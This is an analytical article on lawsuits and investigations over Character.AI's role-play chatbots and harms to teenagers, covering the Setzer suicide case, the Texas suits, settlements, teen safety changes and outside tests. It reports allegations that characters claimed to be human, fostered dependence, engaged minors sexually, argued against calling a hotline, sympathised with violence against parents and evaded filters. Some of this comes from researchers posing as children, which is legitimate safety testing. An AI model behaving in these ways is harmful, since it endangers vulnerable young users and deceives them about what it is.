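# Harms to teenagers from Character.AI's role-play chatbots

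## How Character.AI worked, and the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

Character.AI is a service on which people create chatbot personas, called characters, and talk to them. A character is usually written by one user and published for others, and it may play a film hero, a celebrity, a therapist or an invented person. The service is a companion chatbot, designed for continuing personal or emotional conversation rather than for tasks. From October 2024, families sued its maker, Character Technologies, alleging that its characters drew teenagers into emotional dependence and sexual conversation and encouraged self-harm and suicide. The company introduced a more restricted language model for users under 18 that December, and in November 2025 it ended open-ended chat (conversation with no fixed length, topic or ending) for minors. It agreed to settle the first case in January 2026 and filed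 for bankruptcy in October. No court has found it liable for a death or an injury.

### Origins and the tie to Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 after leaving Google. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, and De Freitas had led the team that built LaMDA, a Google model for conversation. Their reasons for leaving later became an issue in the litigation. Megan Garcia (2024) opened the first lawsuit with *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, which alleged that Google had refused to release their chatbot on safety grounds and that the two men founded a company to get round the refusal. Shazeer gave a different account in a sworn declaration in August 2025, which Garcia (2025) submitted to a US Senate subcommittee with other court papers in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. He said he had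 seen an opportunity to advance generative AI, and his lawyers added that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure. He had also told a podcast in 2023 that the idea was to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

Character.AI opened a public test version in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and followed it in May 2023 with a phone app that was downloaded 1.7 million times in its first week. Garcia's lawyers said that nearly two million people used the service each day in 2023, for an average of two hours a day. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million daily visitors, the great majority of them aged 16 to 30. The service admitted users from the age of 13, and Garcia alleged that it did nothing to verify the ages they gave. Until August 2024, the app's store rating listed it as suitable for twelve-year-olds.

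That same month the company announced a deal with Google, which Garcia valued at $2.7 billion. Google took a non-exclusive licence to the language model and hired back both founders, who had designed the company's technology, and several of their colleagues. Character Technologies continued as a separate company.

### How a character answers

A user creates a character by filling in a form. Garcia listed its fields: a name, a picture, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting that opens every conversation, and a longer "definition". The definition can hold any text, but most people use it for sample dialogue, with each line written as a name, a colon and a message. For example, someone who wants a gruff lighthouse keeper writes a few exchanges in which the keeper is gruff.

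A large language model, which has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, writes the lines for a character such as a lighthouse keeper. The character has no separate program of its own. When a user sends a message, the model uses the creator's description of the character, the sample lines and the conversation so far to write a plausible next line for that character in that scene. The user's answer becomes part of the text, and the model continues from there. In this role-play, the chatbot stays in character and the user joins the story. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, so that they play a character too.

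Under this design, creators write very little of what their characters say. The model generates every line except the greeting, and creators cannot read other people's conversations with their characters. Garcia's lawyers strongly emphasized this. They alleged that the company controlled all the characters, and that in their own tests a character instructed not to behave sexually did so anyway. A federal statute, Section 230, shields online services from most liability for what third parties post, so Garcia wanted the replies to count as the company's own.

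Users could also rate each reply from one to four stars. The ratings mainly changed how that character behaved, but to some degree they also changed the whole system. They reflected whether users liked a reply when they read it, so a reply that broke off a love scene to ask whether the user was safe would probably get few stars. This is an inference from the incentives, as nobody has published data on how ratings affected such replies.

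### What Garcia alleged

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The following account comes from her pleadings, which no court has tested. He talked to many characters, including a teacher and a "licensed" therapist, but mostly to characters modelled on those in *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school's junior basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys character and could not go a single day without it. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media.

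Garcia alleged that several characters engaged her son in sexual role-play, and that the company had built them to seem human. They stuttered, wrote "uhm", displayed typing dots, and often insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* highlights the claim that after Sewell talked about suicide to a character, it kept returning to the subject and at one point asked whether he had a plan. Garcia told the Senate that the chatbot never said it was not human or referred him to a person who could help, and that the service had no way to alert an adult.

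Setzer's parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024, and he found it five days later. He promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and the chatbot replied by asking him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide shortly afterwards, aged 14.

That exchange shows how a system can fail without producing a forbidden word. This analysis is based on how such models work, and no court has ruled on it. In the story, two separated lovers are talking and one offers to return. "Please do" is the obvious next line, and most romance writers would supply it. The model's task was to continue the scene, and it did. But the boy, who his mother says had already confided suicidal thoughts, was asking whether he should go somewhere he could reach only by dying. The law professor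 Eric Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that generative models tend to produce what people want to hear, so "encouragement" of this type is for now inherent in them.

A filter that searches messages for explicit words would have found nothing here, since "home" and "right now" are ordinary words. Catching the meaning would take a system that reads the whole conversation and connects the last line with what the user said days or weeks before. Even that would be difficult, because Sewell had earlier told the character that he would "keep living" and keep trying to get back to her, which on its face is reassuring. A system that flagged every romantic promise to come home would also interrupt many harmless stories. This difficulty does not excuse the absence of any safeguard, if there was none.

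### Judge Conway's order

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, though she later dropped Alphabet from the suit. The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a lawsuit early. A judge decides such motions by assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed nearly all of the claims to proceed.

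Much of the case depended on whether Character.AI is a product. Product liability law, which holds makers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, developed around physical objects. The legal text that Florida follows gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts generally refuse to extend it to words and ideas. Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed a video game for her son's stabbing and lost because the harm came from the game's expressive content. But in a Florida case about a crash involving a Lyft driver, the plaintiff said the Lyft app itself had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed.

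In her complaint, Garcia objected both to what characters had said about sex and suicide and to defects in the app's design. She said it had no age check, no way to report a problem and no setting to exclude indecent content, and that its characters had human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She connected the two by writing that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

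Goldman calls this line "illusory". He argues that app design is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He adds that the government cannot constitutionally force sites to check ages, so the lack of an age check cannot be a defect. That last argument is weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. His main objection is harder to dismiss, though it applies to some of the alleged defects more than others. One can describe a missing report button without quoting anything a character wrote. But the characters' stutters and insistence on being real consist of the words themselves, so a jury would have struggled to separate the design from the dialogue.

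Garcia had two theories of Google's liability: that it was liable as the maker of a component, and that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway said it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology like LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the product would not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised chips. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Conway found it plausible that Google had this knowledge, because of its internal warnings about LaMDA, and that it gave substantial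 help, because it had fitted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs.

Google could have challenged both theories on the evidence. Shazeer swore that the company's model was new and contained no proprietary Google code or data, and that nearly all its computing power came from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. If that is right, the service ran for months before it relied much on Google's chips. Goldman adds that Google might also have shown that somebody fixed the problems its staff had raised in 2021. He also worries that if supplying a model makes the supplier strictly liable for whatever others build on it, companies may stop supplying models.

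The other claims took less space.

- **Negligence.** Florida imposes no general duty to prevent another person's suicide, and the defendants never had custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty on a different footing: by releasing the app they created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Negligence per se**, which treats the breach of a statute as negligence. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online before a child under 16. Neither side properly argued whether text chat qualifies, so the claim survived.
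- **Failure to warn.** It was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers.
- **Deceptive practices.** Garcia never alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held real licences. The claim went forward on the allegation that he took characters for real people.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Conway would not yet say that access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's fees and personal data.
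- **Intentional infliction of emotional distress.** This is the one claim she dismissed, and without leave to amend. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and there was none. The conduct was also aimed at Sewell, and his mother was not present to witness it.

She also kept the two founders, both Californians, in the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them.

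### The dispute over speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied mainly on their users' right to receive speech. They put little weight on their own rights and did not claim that the chatbot had any. In a brief reported in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, the company argued that the Constitution protects speech "regardless of its source". Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying its beer.

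The company still had to show that the output was speech, and in Judge Conway's view it had "fail[ed] to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". It had compared its characters to video-game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts protect, without explaining how they were alike in relevant ways. She looked to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that its owners simply tell to remove "hateful" posts, and asked whether any person had made an expressive choice in the second case. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

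Conway declined to rule for the defendants on whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, and left the question open. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, made the ruling sound broader than it was. It announced that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack the human intention that expression requires, which was the plaintiffs' argument.

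Critics thought even that went too far. In Goldman's view, stringing words together is speech, and the only real question is who the speaker was. The free-speech group FIRE made a fuller argument in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which backed the company's request for an immediate appeal. FIRE argued that people choose a language model's training text and tune its replies, and users steer it with every message, so the output carries the expression of both. Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that the answer "might" differ. FIRE also noted that people are suing AI companies for defamation over chatbot output. Defamation requires a false statement, so those suits would make no sense if output were not speech. FIRE added that if the government could treat output as something other than speech, it could forbid chatbots to criticise officials. The digital-rights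 group EFF made a similar case in a separate brief.

The defamation point is strong, and it is hard to believe that a higher court would have put all chatbot output outside the First Amendment. But choosing training text is very different from choosing a reply, and nobody at Character Technologies decided to tell a 14-year-old "please do". FIRE's best answer comes from Garcia's own pleading, which says that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. She needed that control to make the company responsible, but the more of it she proved, the more the output looked like the company's expression. Neither she nor the company had much interest in saying plainly who was talking to Sewell. Goldman suspects that the company argued from listeners' rights to avoid admitting that it was the publisher, which could hurt it in other suits.

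Calling the chatbot's output speech would not have settled the case either, since some speech can still give rise to liability. Courts have long refused to hold broadcasters and game makers liable for what their work inspired, and FIRE cited a 1979 Florida decision rejecting a claim over a boy's alleged addiction to television violence. But a chatbot, unlike a broadcast, replies to an individual child's messages. Evidence could help determine how much that difference should matter. According to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), three youth organisations had urged the judge not to end such a novel case before either side could investigate the facts.

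### What the order could not establish

Procedure required Conway to take her facts from the complaint. She did not find that the app was defective, that Google knew of any defect, or that a character caused Sewell's death. Causation would probably have been the hardest of these to prove, because Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder and nobody was measuring the app's effect on him. In September 2025 his parents' lawyers told the court that a message he sent to the character minutes before he died was strong evidence of causation. The message is blacked out in the public copy of their brief. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read it either, because the company claimed it as a trade secret. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before a jury could decide it.

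## The Texas case and the other families' lawsuits

On 9 December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia sued, two Texas mothers filed a second case through the same lawyers. A.F. sued for her son J.F., 17, and A.R. for her daughter B.R., 11, using initials to protect the children. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) named Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Alphabet as defendants. Both children were alive, and the alleged harms were mostly changes in mood and behaviour, which can have many causes. No court has tested the mothers' account of either child.

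### The 17-year-old boy

J.F. has high-functioning autism. His mother says he was a kind boy who helped around the house and had never been violent or hurt himself. He had struggled at school just before the pandemic, when the school did not follow his special-education plan, but he did well once his parents taught him at home. They allowed no social media and set his phone to block any app that Apple rated above 12+. Character.AI had a 12+ rating, so he could install it without asking them.

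The families alleged that the boy began using Character.AI in April 2023, at 15. Within months he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to have panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain these changes. When his mother took his phone that October, he punched, kicked and bit her. She took it again a week later while he slept, and found a message urging a younger sibling to download the app. His parents had not known until then that he used it.

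According to the complaint, a character called Shonie brought up self-harm without J.F. asking about it. It wrote that it had hurt itself when it was sad and that this was a relief, but that it feared he would not love it if he knew. J.F. later began to injure himself, and another character blamed his parents for the injuries. When he said he planned to show his parents the injuries so that they could help, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care", and he answered, "You're right."

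One character instead asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to call a hotline. The lawyers used this as evidence that the app had no general safeguard, since whether J.F. heard about a hotline depended on which character he was talking to. Their claim that the app was the first to bring up self-harm is harder to assess, because A.F. had only the screenshots she could capture. The company held the rest of J.F.'s conversations, so she could not show that he had never mentioned self-harm in an earlier chat.

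His parents limited him to two hours of free screen time a day, and he complained about this to several characters. In the reply that became the best-known part of the case, a character brought up news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and wrote that it could partly understand why (Michigan Public, 2024). The lawyers said this told J.F. that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to the limits, and in a heading they accused the chatbot of encouraging him to do it. The message itself expresses sympathy with children who kill, but does not propose that he should. Such sympathy could still be dangerous to an angry boy who was fighting his parents over his phone. A character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish also urged him to "just do something about it".

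A smaller exchange better illustrates how the conversations went wrong. J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree". A character replied that they were "way too protective" and would not let him grow up. His criticism was mild and qualified, but the reply removed the qualification. A friend in a teenage drama would probably say the same, so the reply suited the role-play. The legal complaint calls this sycophancy and attributes it to training that favours replies users like. It also says that J.F.'s own conversations did not naturally lead to such replies. That is doubtful for the messages about his parents, since most of them answered a grievance he had raised. It is more plausible for the messages about self-harm, if Shonie did raise the subject first.

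### The 11-year-old girl

B.R. was nine when an older child at a youth group showed her the app. She downloaded it, presumably by registering as someone older, and used it for almost two years until her mother found out in October 2024. The families alleged that characters consistently exposed her to "hypersexualized interactions", and that she developed sexualised behaviour too early as a result. They also alleged that the company collected her personal data without her mother's consent, which a federal privacy law requires for children under 13.

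Her part of the case was thin. The company's lawyers pointed out that the complaint did not identify any message she had received, and the account they traced to her dated only from August 2024. They also objected that J.F.'s account dated from July 2023, although the complaint said he had downloaded the app in April. The phone app did not come out until late May. The lawyers accepted that either child might have used the service earlier without an account, or through other accounts. The dates matter most for J.F., because his mother's case relied on his decline starting after he first used the service. If he first used it in July, some of the decline may have come earlier.

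### What the families wanted

The families asked for damages, including punitive damages, and for a court order taking Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. The order would cover adults too unless the company adopted reliable age assurance, meaning a way to check or estimate ages beyond asking for a birth date. The families also asked for filters on self-harm content, warnings to parents, and "algorithmic disgorgement". This would require the company to delete any models it had built with improperly obtained data, and could have destroyed its main asset.

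The company replied in March 2025 that it "cares deeply about the well-being of its users" but called the claims "without legal merit". Google stressed it was a separate company. Neither had to answer the allegations in detail, because the defendants first asked the judge to send the dispute out of court.

### The fight over arbitration

Character.AI's terms of service required all disputes to go to arbitration, a private hearing without a jury before a decision-maker whom the parties pay. Both children had accepted the terms when they opened accounts. In a motion that A.F. (2025) attached to her Senate statement, *Testimony of A.F.*, the company argued that a contract with a minor is valid until the minor cancels it, so being under age is a defence to the contract and does not mean that no contract existed. It also argued that, under the terms, an arbitrator would decide any dispute about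 whether the arbitration clause was enforceable, so only an arbitrator, not the judge, could decide whether the children were free of the clause.

In case the judge rejected its first argument, the company also argued that a minor cannot cancel a contract and keep its benefits. It pointed out that someone had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after she sued. To show how dependent J.F. was, the mothers had written in their complaint that he would go back to the app at the first chance. The company quoted this as evidence that he meant to keep benefiting from the contract.

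In MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025), the parents called the clause "buried" and the defendants' strategy "heads I win, tails you lose", but said they had no practical choice except to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable. A.F. later explained to the Senate that the company had made clear the family would otherwise spend years in appeals. Judge Roy Payne granted the defendants' requests to arbitrate in April 2025, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025), and gave his reasons only orally. Four weeks later, Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in open court.

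A.F. testified in September 2025 that the contract capped the company's liability at $100, and that the company refused to take part in the arbitration once she had begun it. She also said it had made J.F. give a deposition while he was in a psychiatric institution, against his treatment team's advice. By the time she testified, he was living in a residential treatment centre and needed constant monitoring. His parents had found the app nearly two years earlier and taken away the devices on which they knew he could use it. His condition may reflect lasting damage from the app or an illness with other causes, and a trial would have had to distinguish between them.

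An arbitrator then decided that the claims of one of the two children fell outside the arbitration clause. In October, the court allowed that child's case to resume, as reported in Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The arbitration dispute had taken six months and had not resolved any of the claims about the chatbot.

### Juliana Peralta and the suits of September 2025

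Three more families sued in the week of A.F.'s testimony, two in Colorado and one in New York. Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, had died by suicide on 8 November 2023, aged 13. She died more than three months before Sewell Setzer and almost a year before any family sued, so her parents could not have learned of the risk from an earlier public case.

She was an honour-roll student who loved art. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports her parents' allegation that she felt isolated when she began to confide in Hero, a character from a video game. Hero encouraged her to rely on it. According to the lawsuit, as described in The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025), she told Hero several times that she planned to kill herself, and it never offered resources or help. Her parents also alleged that other characters drew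 her into sexual conversations.

This failure differs from the one A.F. alleged, because Hero did not turn Juliana against her family or talk her into hurting herself. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* says that it answered her with empathy and loyalty. A real friend who heard the same thing would, one hopes, tell an adult rather than go on comforting her indefinitely, as a friend in a story can. The complaint was that nothing in the system alerted an adult, and that Hero's kindness gave her a reason to keep talking to it instead.

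Juliana and Sewell had both written "I will shift" in their journals. The lawyers took this as a sign that both believed they could join their characters in another reality. But "reality shifting", the attempt to move one's mind into a fictional world, was popular among teenagers online before Character.AI existed, so both children could have come across it elsewhere. The entries show how seriously they took the fiction, but they are weaker evidence of where they got the idea.

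The second Colorado suit alleged sexual abuse by chatbots, and the New York suit concerned a suicide attempt. The four children whose histories are best known differed considerably. Every entry below about their use of the chatbots and the harm to them is an allegation.

| Child | Age | Length of use | Characters | Alleged harm | Known difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | 14 at death | About 10 months | Mostly a romantic partner from *Game of Thrones* | Dependence, sexual role-play, suicide | Anxiety and a mood disorder, diagnosed during use |
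| J.F. | 15 at first use | About 7 months before discovery; 4 by the company's account date | Friends, a celebrity, a psychologist | Self-harm, violence at home, withdrawal | Autism; earlier trouble at school |
| B.R. | 9 at first use | Almost 2 years; the company traced an account 2 months old | Sexualised characters | Premature sexualised behaviour | None alleged |
| Juliana Peralta | 13 at death | Some months | Hero, as a confidant | Sexual conversations, suicide | Isolation from friends |

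The similarities between these cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because one law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, brought them all and could choose which to file. Hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain, another of the families' lawyers, to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). Lawyers choose the strongest cases from such a pool, so the lawsuits cannot show how often the app harmed its users. They do make it less likely that a single badly written character was at fault. The children talked to characters playing a lover, a confidant, a celebrity and a psychologist. Different users had written these characters, but they all relied on the company's model and safeguards.

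### The January 2026 settlements

Court filings of 7 January 2026 disclosed an agreement to settle the suits in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies had reached a "settlement in principle". The agreement was also expected to cover Shazeer, De Freitas and Alphabet. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability.

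After an agreement in principle, the parties still have to finalize the settlement, and a court usually has to approve it if the claim is a minor's. In mid-February, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) still referred to settlements that "may soon arrive". It also quoted a joint statement in which the company and the families' law firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. Thirteen months earlier, the same firm had called the app "a defective and deadly product". The parties presumably negotiated the statement's wording, so it is poor evidence that the steps worked.

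At least one injury suit was newer than the others. In December 2025, a Virginia family alleged that the chatbot had sexual conversations with an 11-year-old (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025). Nolan does not mention this suit in describing the January agreement.

No jury heard evidence on causation in any of the settled cases. The parties in Garcia's case were still gathering evidence, the Texas case had spent much of 2025 in arbitration, and the September suits were under four months old. A trial would have needed the full chat logs, the children's medical records and experts willing to say what would have happened without the app. Both sides had reason to avoid a trial, since the families might have lost on causation or on the First Amendment, and the defendants would have had to show a jury what their product had written to children.

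### The suits against OpenAI

By then the same lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and Jain's organisation, had also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They filed seven suits in November 2025. One concerns a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly goaded him into ignoring his family. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, had already sued OpenAI that August through another firm.

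ChatGPT is a general assistant, and Adam was not role-playing with it. His parents allege that it became his "closest confidant", validated his most destructive thoughts and acted as a "suicide coach". Sewell's last exchange could be read as a scene between two lovers, so Character.AI could have argued that the model mistook his messages for fiction. That argument is harder for OpenAI to make because Adam was writing about his own life.

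But OpenAI has a defence that Character Technologies lacked on the facts alleged by Garcia and Juliana Peralta's parents, who said their children were never referred to help. In its answer to the Raine suit, which Calvert quotes, OpenAI says that ChatGPT repeatedly refused Adam's queries about self-harm and directed him to crisis lines, relatives and other help more than 100 times. It also disputes what caused his death and points to problems he already had. The dispute in Adam's case is whether a chatbot that repeatedly gave the right advice can still be defective if it also gave the other replies his parents describe.

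## Safety changes for teenagers, and tests of whether they worked

Character Technologies announced a crisis notice on 23 October 2024, as news of Garcia's lawsuit broke. If the software detects keywords related to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up directs the user to a national prevention lifeline, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The notice would not have appeared during Sewell Setzer's last exchange, which contained no such keywords. Reporters soon found that it usually failed to appear even when users said outright that they wanted to die.

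### The crisis notice and Futurism's tests

The technology news site Futurism tested the pop-up notice on several characters with suicidal themes. It rarely appeared, even when testers explicitly and urgently declared suicidal intent. Harrison Dupré wrote in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that this had hardly changed weeks later. Harrison Dupré (2026) recalled in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that one character took offence when a tester wanted to seek human help, and argued against calling a hotline.

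Simple keyword searches turned up many more characters of this kind. For a story about self-harm, Futurism used an account with a stated age of 14. A character whose profile offered support to people who hurt themselves immediately began a graphic scene. When the tester wrote that they couldn't stop, the character asked why not, and the platform showed no notice.

For a story about eating disorders, a Futurism tester set their age to 16 and gave a healthy height and weight. Two characters playing diet coaches still urged the tester to lose weight. A third, a "virtual boyfriend", said that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders and that only it could help. Earlier that November, Futurism had found characters that started role-play of child sexual abuse without prompting.

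In response to the eating-disorder story, Character.AI said it would remove characters that broke its rules. It took down some of the characters that Futurism had flagged and left others up. The company said its staff moderated the hundreds of thousands of characters that users created every day, partly with lists of blocked words. Such lists are easy to get around, and one of the diet coaches had a name with numerals in place of letters. Removing a character also doesn't make the company's model any less likely to play the next one.

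### The teen model

On 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate language model for users under 18. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes tighter limits on the model's replies, mainly to prevent romantic or suggestive scenes, and better filters on teenagers' messages.

The company also restricted teenagers' ability to edit a character's replies. A user who rewrote a tame reply as a suggestive one could get the model to continue in the same way. A filter that checked only the user's own messages would have missed the edit.

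Two other changes were reminders. The app would notify users when they had spent an hour on it, and minors would have fewer options to change this setting. A more prominent disclaimer would remind users that the character was not a real person and that its words were fiction.

These changes depended on knowing who was under 18, and Character.AI told CBS News that users reported their own ages. Its sign-up page stopped people who were rejected from trying again with a new birth date. But a child who gave an adult's birth date on the first attempt would get the adult model.

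The safety changes did not involve parents until March 2025, when the company introduced a weekly email report for them. The report shows a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talk to most and the time spent with each, but not the conversations themselves, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Garcia might have learned from such a report that her son spent hours with a character from *Game of Thrones*, but not that he had talked to it about suicide.

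Some teenagers use a chatbot to talk about things they are not ready to tell their parents, which is a reason to keep the text private. The bigger weakness was that the teenager had to add the parent's address, and a teenager who is hiding an app is unlikely to sign a parent up for reports about it. The parents in the first two lawsuits all said they had not known that their children used the service, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

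In April 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated the service an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and on adults, and two doctors at a Stanford mental-health laboratory advised them. The chatbots refused many prompts from the teen accounts, which is some evidence that the new model helped, but testers still got sexual conversation and other harmful replies from the new model.

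Their most specific finding was that, for some testers, the limits on teen accounts seemed not to apply in voice conversations. In one conversation, a character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had clearly said they were 14. The app transcribed these conversations into the chat window, so the company's text filters could presumably have checked them.

The assessment is less reliable on past harm. It lists a character encouraging a 14-year-old to take his own life as a documented case, but this is Garcia's allegation, and no court has decided whether it is true.

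### Fifty hours on children's accounts

Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, ran the most detailed outside test, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (ParentsTogether Action, 2025). It came out in September 2025, nine months after the teen model. Adult researchers opened five new accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15. One child was a lonely 13-year-old with autism and depression, and another was a 15-year-old whose father had lost his job. The researchers registered each account at the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which they had to register as 13.

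The researchers chose ten characters to suit each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24 characters whose replies were perfunctory and went back to the other 26 for conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, which they sorted into five types.

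| Type of harm | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters telling a child to hide a romance from parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, or to feel abandoned when the child was away |
| Violence, and harm to self or others | 98 | Suggesting robbery or a staged kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Telling a child to stop prescribed medication and conceal it |
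| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Helping to plan the humiliation of a transgender classmate |

The 669 harmful replies work out at about one every five minutes. The researchers counted replies rather than incidents, so one long sexual scene could add dozens to the total. They also raised some of the sensitive topics themselves and dropped the dull characters, which left the ones most likely to take a topic further. They ran no adult accounts for comparison, so the figures cannot show how much worse the replies would have been without the teen model.

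Even so, the test is strong evidence that the teen model did not work as intended. The company could see from each account that the user was a minor, and the user then said so in the chat. Adult characters still flirted with these children and simulated sexual acts with them.

A filter can block one message without stopping the role-play. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a conversation, quoted in a later court filing, between a character who said he was 21 and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. After the service filtered a message during a sexual exchange, the character suggested moving to a private chat, as a man in that story might.

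That month, the company publicly defended itself by saying that users' characters were "intended for entertainment" and that every chat carried a prominent disclaimer (Fortune, 2025). This general statement about the service did not address the test, in which researchers had found characters that contradicted the disclaimer. A dermatologist character gave a 13-year-old medical advice and then claimed to be a real human. When a 15-year-old told a character modelled on the American footballer Patrick Mahomes that his mother said it was AI, the character disputed this.

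### What a tester posing as a child can measure

An adult tester posing as a child can prove that a safeguard fails. One sexual reply to a user who has given her age as 12 is enough, even if the 12-year-old is invented. Such tests do not measure how often real children get these replies, because that depends on what the children type, which characters they choose and how long they stay, whereas testers make these choices to look for harm.

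In an October 2026 test of ChatGPT, the results depended heavily on how the testers behaved. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about dangerous subjects from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. By Brinsa's account, its researchers judged 41% of the first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each question that had received a safe answer, often saying it was for homework or fiction, and the figure rose to 82%. Brinsa points out that neither number measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer.

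Short tests could also understate the danger to the small number of teenagers who have long relationships with characters, if those relationships make the replies worse. Sewell used Character.AI for about ten months, and no tester has formed an attachment to a character over that long a period. The best way to find out would be for independent researchers to draw a random sample of minors' conversations from the company's records, with strict protection for the children's privacy.

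### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day at first and gradually lowered the limit. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, called this "the right thing to do" because of unanswered questions about how chatbots affect teenagers in the long run. Creative Collaboration reported that he also mentioned OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. His reasoning went further than the earlier measures, which were based on the assumption that teenagers could safely talk to characters for as long as they liked if the replies were clean enough.

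To enforce its ban on minors, the company built an "age assurance model", which estimates a user's age from the types of character they talk to, along with other data from the site and from third parties, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company ran new and existing users through this model and moved anyone classed as a minor to the teen version. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) adds that the company planned to use Persona, an outside age-checking firm, with facial recognition and government identity documents as a last resort.

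An estimate like this will sometimes be wrong. It may classify an adult who likes school dramas as a teenager, or a 15-year-old who mostly talks to historical figures as an adult. The adult can correct the mistake with a document that proves their age, but the 15-year-old has no reason to correct it.

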